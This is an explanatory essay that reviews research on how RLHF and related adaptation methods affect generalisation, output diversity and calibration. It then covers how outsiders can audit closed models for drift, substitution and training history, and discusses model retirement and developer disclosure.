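People send chatbots many requests unlike anything in the training data. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested how supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and RLHF perform on such requests.

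The summarisation experiments fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, built a reward model from about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty. The instruction-following experiments used the AlpacaFarm models. Rejection sampling, which here selects from 16 responses by the supervised model, is a useful control because it uses the same preference data as RLHF but does not change the supervised model's weights.

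GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person, and each response to an instruction against one from text-davinci-003. The three methods ranked in the same order on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Methods, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | News articles | Rejection sampling, RLHF, supervised |
| Following instructions | New instructions generated in the same way as the training set | A mixed public collection; instructions with several steps | RLHF, rejection sampling, supervised |

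RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test but did not always generalise better. RLHF, rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning all lost about the same amount of performance when tested on news articles instead of Reddit posts, so RLHF kept the lead it already had. Its performance dropped much less than the supervised model's only on multi-step instructions, such as a request to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. Rejection sampling also beat supervised fine-tuning on every test, so at least part of RLHF's advantage must come from the preference data and not from reinforcement learning itself.

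The result for news articles depends heavily on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary over the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. People who judged the same summaries chose each model's 30% of the time. That sample is too small to overturn the main result, and on a larger set of existing comparisons GPT-4's choices matched people's about as often as people's matched each other's. But the check leaves the size of the RLHF model's advantage uncertain.

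### Less varied responses

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed. RLHF greatly reduced the variety of both wording and meaning. They repeated the experiment on OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, and the table gives those results. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Measure | Supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
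| Meaning, summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the supervised model's. With LLaMA 7B, RLHF did slightly reduce variety across posts, and Kirk and colleagues presented this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse across different inputs. The effect is absent from the last two rows of the table.

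This is close to the test missing from the dispute over text-davinci-002, since both models share a base, but it covers only one task. On instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures were designed for short texts. They tried to preserve variety by strengthening the KL penalty, but variety fell further and the summaries got worse.

Kirk and colleagues did not report the base model's variety, so we cannot tell from their figures how much supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at every stage for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, which comes in several versions adapted from one base model. Their figures are averages over 15 tasks and give the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's.

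| Version | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lost the most variety in the supervised stage. Think's examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, which probably explains why Think lost so much variety so early. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's supervised checkpoint and recovered some of the variety Think had lost. RL-Zero was adapted only with reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its variety, but its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

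Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because wrong answers add variety too. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the stories by Think and Instruct were much more alike than the base model's, but the model used as a judge chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

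### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI gave the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF model the same multiple-choice exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. Each prompt included worked questions with explanations, which showed the base model what form of answer to give. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on a plain request or an essay question.

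GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but its score rose substantially after RLHF. OpenAI did not publish separate results for a supervised stage, so "after RLHF" here means after all of GPT-4's adaptation.

Adaptation also damaged GPT-4's calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of about 70%, about 70% of them are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 was about as confident, only 55% of its answers were right.

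OpenAI plotted calibration curves for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy, and the adapted model's points were much further away.

There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to make a model overconfident. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. The average loss in next-token prediction is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, a model that picks A 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always picks A gets 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence, although a KL penalty limits this shift. OpenAI did not say whether this is what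 happened to GPT-4.

Instruction tuning, like reinforcement learning, may make models overconfident. *BaseCal* (2026) reports overconfidence after both instruction tuning and RLHF, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds instruction-tuned models worse calibrated than their base models, whatever conversation format the prompt uses. But in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised another copy's accuracy but did not fix the underlying calibration problem. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, which ordinary instruction data seldom includes.

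The adapted GPT-4 could still indicate its uncertainty to some extent. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the confidence it stated in words was much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

### Is adaptation superficial?

The exam results fit a broader claim that *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that adaptation teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to adapt it.

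Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and chose 50 from an existing instruction dataset. LIMA had no preference training. Crowdworkers compared its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's response preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
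| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. All four competitors also started from base models other than LIMA's. In the only comparison that kept the base model fixed, the researchers trained another copy of LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and crowdworkers generally preferred LIMA. This is good evidence that the quality of examples can matter more than their number, but neither model was trained with RLHF, so the comparison cannot show that RLHF is unnecessary.

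The imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues showed that preferences don't measure knowledge well either. LIMA gave safe responses to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

Tests that allow several attempts support the hypothesis better. On the school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and Think was right 93% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. The base model could already produce correct answers, and adaptation made it do so reliably. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern during training, in which the model being trained with reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the starting model did with the same number of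 samples.

Most of the evidence that adaptation was not purely superficial comes from harder tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what adapted models had learned and added only that to the base models. This was enough to make responses safe and non-toxic, but the base models still trailed the adapted ones on mathematics and TruthfulQA. FLAN's entailment results also support this view, since instruction tuning helped the base model but worked examples in the prompt did not.

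Part of the disagreement is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters rely on three different findings: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Critics can exploit vague terms such as "knowledge". Pretraining seems to supply much of what adapted models can do, but the claim that adaptation changes only style is too strong.

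### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, an arithmetic card game and navigating real streets from images. It tested the trained models after changing the rules, such as the value of the face cards, or the appearance of the task. The models trained with reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while those with only supervised training tended to keep applying the old rules. Reinforcement learning still needed a supervised stage first to make the model's output format stable.

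*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes how far this extends. It argues that the supervised models in the original study were trained only briefly, and that other comparisons used uneven data or weak base models. Some comparisons also started from models that were already instruction-tuned, which makes it hard to separate the effects of earlier adaptation from those of the new training.

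Training methods compared on the same base model can still differ in other ways. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), both methods started from the same Qwen models and made one pass through the data. But the supervised copies were trained on another model's worked solutions, while the reinforcement learning copies were trained on their own attempts. The supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so each step changed the weights much more. Either difference could affect how well a model performs on new tasks.

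*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why reinforcement learning should help when the feedback comes from a fixed set of human preferences, which *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* does not explain. A reward model cannot contain more information than the preference data it was trained on, and the language model's own samples add none, so training directly on the data should in principle work as well. The paper's best-supported explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from the data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that standard. If so, reinforcement learning's advantage should shrink when judging is as hard as writing.

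### Human preferences and checkable answers

The card game and the mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. AlpacaFarm, LIMA, the study by Kirk and colleagues, and OpenAI's main evaluation of InstructGPT measured what people or GPT-4 preferred. A result from one group does not necessarily apply to the other, because the rewards fail in different ways.

A reward model only estimates what people want. *AlpacaFarm* found that with more training against its reward model, people liked the responses more up to a point and then less, even as the reward kept rising. A program that checks a sum does not have this weakness. The kind of check also affects how much variety a model keeps. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the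 card game as evidence about ChatGPT's RLHF, or Kirk and colleagues' summaries as evidence about a model trained on mathematics.

### Why GPT-4 and Flan-T5 cannot settle the matter

On MMLU, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4%. GPT-4 had RLHF and Flan-T5 had only instruction tuning, but the difference in scores doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF because the two were also built on different pretrained models.

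The two models also differ in size, pretraining method and pretraining data. OpenAI included part of the training set of the mathematics test GSM8K in GPT-4's pretraining data, which complicates any comparison on that test.

OpenAI obtained the 86.4% from the GPT-4 base model, before any adaptation, so RLHF contributed nothing to the 34-point lead.

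## Can anyone check what was done to a closed model?

An outsider can often check which model an API is serving and measure how that model behaves, but checking how the developer trained it is much harder. Researchers were wrong about how text-davinci-002 was trained because they treated good evidence about its behaviour as evidence about its training. The table lists four kinds of access and what each adds to reading a model's responses.

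| Access | Which checkpoint answered? | How does it behave? | How did the developer train it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The auditor can run the stated model and compare its responses with the API's | The auditor can repeat any test and read the model's internal states | Little help without records of the training |
| Token probabilities | Very small changes become detectable | Direct figures for the model's confidence | Weak clues at most |
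| Base version | Little help | A comparison shows what adaptation changed | The total effect of adaptation, but not its stages |
| Training data and code | The order of the data can link a model to one pretraining run | The auditor can look for test questions in the data | The auditor can rerun the stages, or leave one out |

### Why weights are not enough

Llama 2-Chat shows that open weights are not enough to fully check how a model was trained. Nobody outside Meta can rerun its preference training or test the effect of leaving out the safety reward model, because Meta did not release the comparisons or the reward models. If Meta's paper had given the wrong number of RLHF rounds, outsiders could not detect the mistake from the weights.

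For Tülu 3, Ai2 published the adaptation data, training code and checkpoints. A researcher who doubts that the preference stage mattered can skip it, run the last stage from the supervised checkpoint, and compare the result with Ai2's. Outsiders can't retrace the model's pretraining, because Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public. For its OLMo models, Ai2 released the pretraining data too. Few groups could afford to repeat all of that training, but researchers can still inspect the data and rerun the less expensive stages.

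### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Outsiders have mostly studied the behaviour of closed models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the study became famous for finding that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

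In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their account, GPT-4's default guess had changed, but it had not lost an ability. They also objected that the study had marked code as a failure if the model added any text around it, without checking whether the code was right.

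Chen and colleagues dealt with both points in a revised version. They added 500 composite numbers and scored the code again after removing the extra text.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
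| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered, with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

GPT-4 got better at programming, at least on these 50 easy problems. Its results looked worse because it had started wrapping its code in formatting marks that stopped the code from running.

The result for primes partly holds. If the March version still labelled about 97.6% of the primes correctly, its overall score of 84.0% implies that it got about 70% of the composites right. Roughly two-thirds of the composite numbers in the test's range are even or end in 5, so the March version may have labelled those correctly and answered "prime" for the rest. That would also fit the critics' result, because they had removed all numbers with small factors. In June, GPT-4 mostly stopped writing out its steps, even when prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

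Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers often change through fine-tuning. The large drop in how often the model gave opinions or answered sensitive questions looks like a change in behaviour. But readers cannot tell from the figures what OpenAI did between March and June. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger "safety layer", which could mean more RLHF, new supervised examples or a filter outside the model.

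OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study compares known checkpoints and does not reveal an unannounced change. Unannounced changes are harder to detect. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers over several months and found that its score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The researchers could only infer that OpenAI had updated the model.

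### How much change is real?

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some apparent drift is only noise. Chen and colleagues ran the same opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, well beyond that noise.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) says that many studies of drift don't state how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to test questions seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off,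 its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Measurements of its internal states showed the same steady shift even when its answers seemed unaffected.

Kaplan could take those measurements because the weights were available. Someone testing a closed model sees only its answers, and extra training could change the model a lot without changing its answers to a particular set of questions.

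### Is the API serving the stated model?

Statistical tests can check whether two sources of text are the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to an API and to a reference copy of the model, then compare the two sets of responses. Let y and y′ be two responses from the reference and z and z′ two from the API. The distance between the sources is:

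D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here k counts the positions at which two responses have the same character or token, and E is an average over pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses from the same source agree at 20 positions on average. If mixed pairs, with one response from each source, also agree at 20, D is 0, but if they agree at only 12, D is 20 + 20 − 24 = 16. To judge whether 16 is a lot, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and see how often chance gives a distance that large.

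In simulations with about 250 responses and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered copies of a model a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's offering of one of four Llama models from Meta, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Lower precision or a software fault could also cause such differences, so they do not prove that the providers had swapped the model.

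Honest providers also use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by measuring how improbable each response is under the stated model and adjusting the temperature to fit the whole batch. It then counts the responses that are still far too improbable. This can catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. But an older checkpoint from the same family can be the hardest substitute to detect. In one simulation, the previous release of the same Qwen model answered 10% of ordinary user requests, and the test's detection rate was zero.

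Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4 or Claude. They can instead use the developer's own API as the reference and compare it with the service from companies that resell access to the model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about facts so obscure that the official model can barely recall them or gives the same wrong answer every time. A different model seldom makes the same mistakes.

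| Test | Reference it needs | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The model's weights, or earlier responses | Median of 77.4% for altered copies | Set at 5% |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of 200 requests diverted | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
| Fang and colleagues | The official API | 155 of 155 full substitutions | 0 of 16 |

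The detection rates are not directly comparable, because replacing a model completely is much easier to spot than diverting a tenth of its requests. Sixteen trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%, although Fang and colleagues had none in another 30 trials with varied settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports a similarly clear separation for 240 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute, using 250 requests per audit.

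These tests matter for research as well as for customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of closed models whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. A paper that used such a service may attribute its results to the wrong model.

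None of this lets a customer check the developer itself. If OpenAI changed a model on its own API before the auditor collected the reference answers, a reseller offering the changed model would still pass the audit.

### What token probabilities add

An auditor can also check whether an API has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because the probabilities vary a little between identical requests, they compare averages over many requests.

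In experiments on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by outside companies. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints but one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

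The method cannot identify what changed, because new chips, different software and further training can all shift the probabilities. The two companies that replied to the researchers' questions would not give details. The method also works only where the provider returns probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers.

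### From outputs back to training

At least one method can infer something about a model's training from its outputs. Language models remember text from late in pretraining slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model descends from another:

1. They take passages from a known pretraining run, together with the order in which the model saw them.
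2. They measure the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage.
3. They calculate the correlation between the probabilities and the order. If the suspect model has nothing to do with that run, and the developer had shuffled the data, the correlation should be close to zero.

They tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. The evidence of pretraining therefore usually survives adaptation.

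The test requires the training data in its original order, which is public for Pythia and OLMo but not for GPT-3 or GPT-4. OpenAI could use it to show that someone had built a product on its model, but outsiders could not use it to find out which base model OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The test also shows only which model another model was derived from, not how it was adapted.

A model's outputs may not reveal whether it was trained with RLHF or DPO. DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty aim for the same ideal model if they use the same preference data, reference model and penalty. If both reached it, the two models would give every response the same probability, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Real training falls short of the ideal and may leave traces of the method. But to learn what those traces look like, an outsider would need models trained both ways from the same base, and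 only the developer of a closed model can make those.

Copying adds a further problem, since imitation models can show traits of ChatGPT's RLHF without having had any themselves.

### When OpenAI retired its models

Outsiders can no longer repeat even the behavioural tests on most of OpenAI's early models. The dates below come from a summer 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | State | Shutdown date |
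|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | Base models | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 | Adapted | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Adapted | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | Adapted | 26 March 2026 |
| davinci-002 | Base model | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Adapted | 23 October 2026 |

The last two dates were still in the future at that point. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed all three models from its list of upcoming shutdowns. It had therefore almost certainly shut them down, although the newer list does not confirm this because it covers only future shutdowns.

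OpenAI's standard API no longer offers any of the four snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared, or gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of ChatGPT that Meta compared with Llama 2-Chat. Researchers can reanalyse the responses that Chen and colleagues published, but cannot put new questions to the same models.

OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, so a model may stay available longer there. Customers' fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 were due to keep working until 23 October, almost a month longer than the base model.

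OpenAI gave customers six months' notice of the October shutdowns and said the change would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained about losing models they had spent a long time fine-tuning. In March 2023, OpenAI had given only three days' notice before ending its Codex models. According to *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), this undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. The Codex shutdown may not have been complete, because OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 again under January 2024.

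A retired model could be tested again if its developer kept the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not give outsiders access to them. In March 2024, xAI released the weights of its 2023 model Grok-1, but only for the base model, so outsiders still cannot examine the adapted version that customers used. OpenAI does not commit on its retirement page to keeping old weights or sharing them.

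### What developers disclose

When testing can't show what was done to a model, outsiders depend on documents. In June 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues surveyed 15 projects that offered open alternatives to ChatGPT, and rated each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including code, weights, training data and the quality of documentation. At most half of the projects shared the data from the stage labeled RLHF in the survey, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

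The survey uses "RLHF" loosely. It describes all 15 projects as language models with RLHF, but one of the two it ranks highest is based on BLOOMZ, which had only instruction tuning. For BLOOMZ, open "RLHF data" can only mean open instruction data. Readers therefore can't rely on even a careful survey of openness to learn how a model was adapted.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that large developers have since become less open. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Newly added questions and companies may explain part of the fall. The index also gives credit for publishing information, which doesn't prove that the information is true.

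The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, its methods and the main design choices. The duties differ by audience:

- Regulators, meaning the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, can ask for the full documentation, but must keep trade secrets confidential.
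- Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter account of what it can and cannot do.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Regulators could therefore learn whether a new closed model was trained with RLHF, while researchers would still have to guess. Regulators will probably learn little from the Act about the models of 2020 to 2023. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market in August 2025, and by then OpenAI's models from those years will have been off its standard API for at least nine months.

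### The case for and against secrecy

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4's training. The commercial argument is strongest for data, because preference data are expensive to collect and a rival could use published comparisons without paying for them. The argument is weaker for the name of a method, because OpenAI had already listed which text-davinci models used FeedME and which used PPO, on a public page it later took down.

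Retiring a model further weakens the commercial argument for secrecy but does not remove it, because OpenAI, for example, may still be using the data and techniques behind GPT-4 in its newer models. The company would reveal much less by stating only which checkpoint each retired model started from and which stages of training followed.

Liesenfeld and colleagues find the safety argument "hard to take seriously", because companies that make it have released products that already cause harm. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but a company with a harmful product can still have training details that would make things worse if published, such as the prompts that testers used to get dangerous answers out of a model. The developer could keep those details secret and still publish the order of the training stages.

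Privacy is a better reason for withholding some of the data. The customers whose prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, for example, may have typed things they would not want strangers to read. An independent auditor could examine such prompts and the training records in confidence, and publish only whether the developer's description was accurate.
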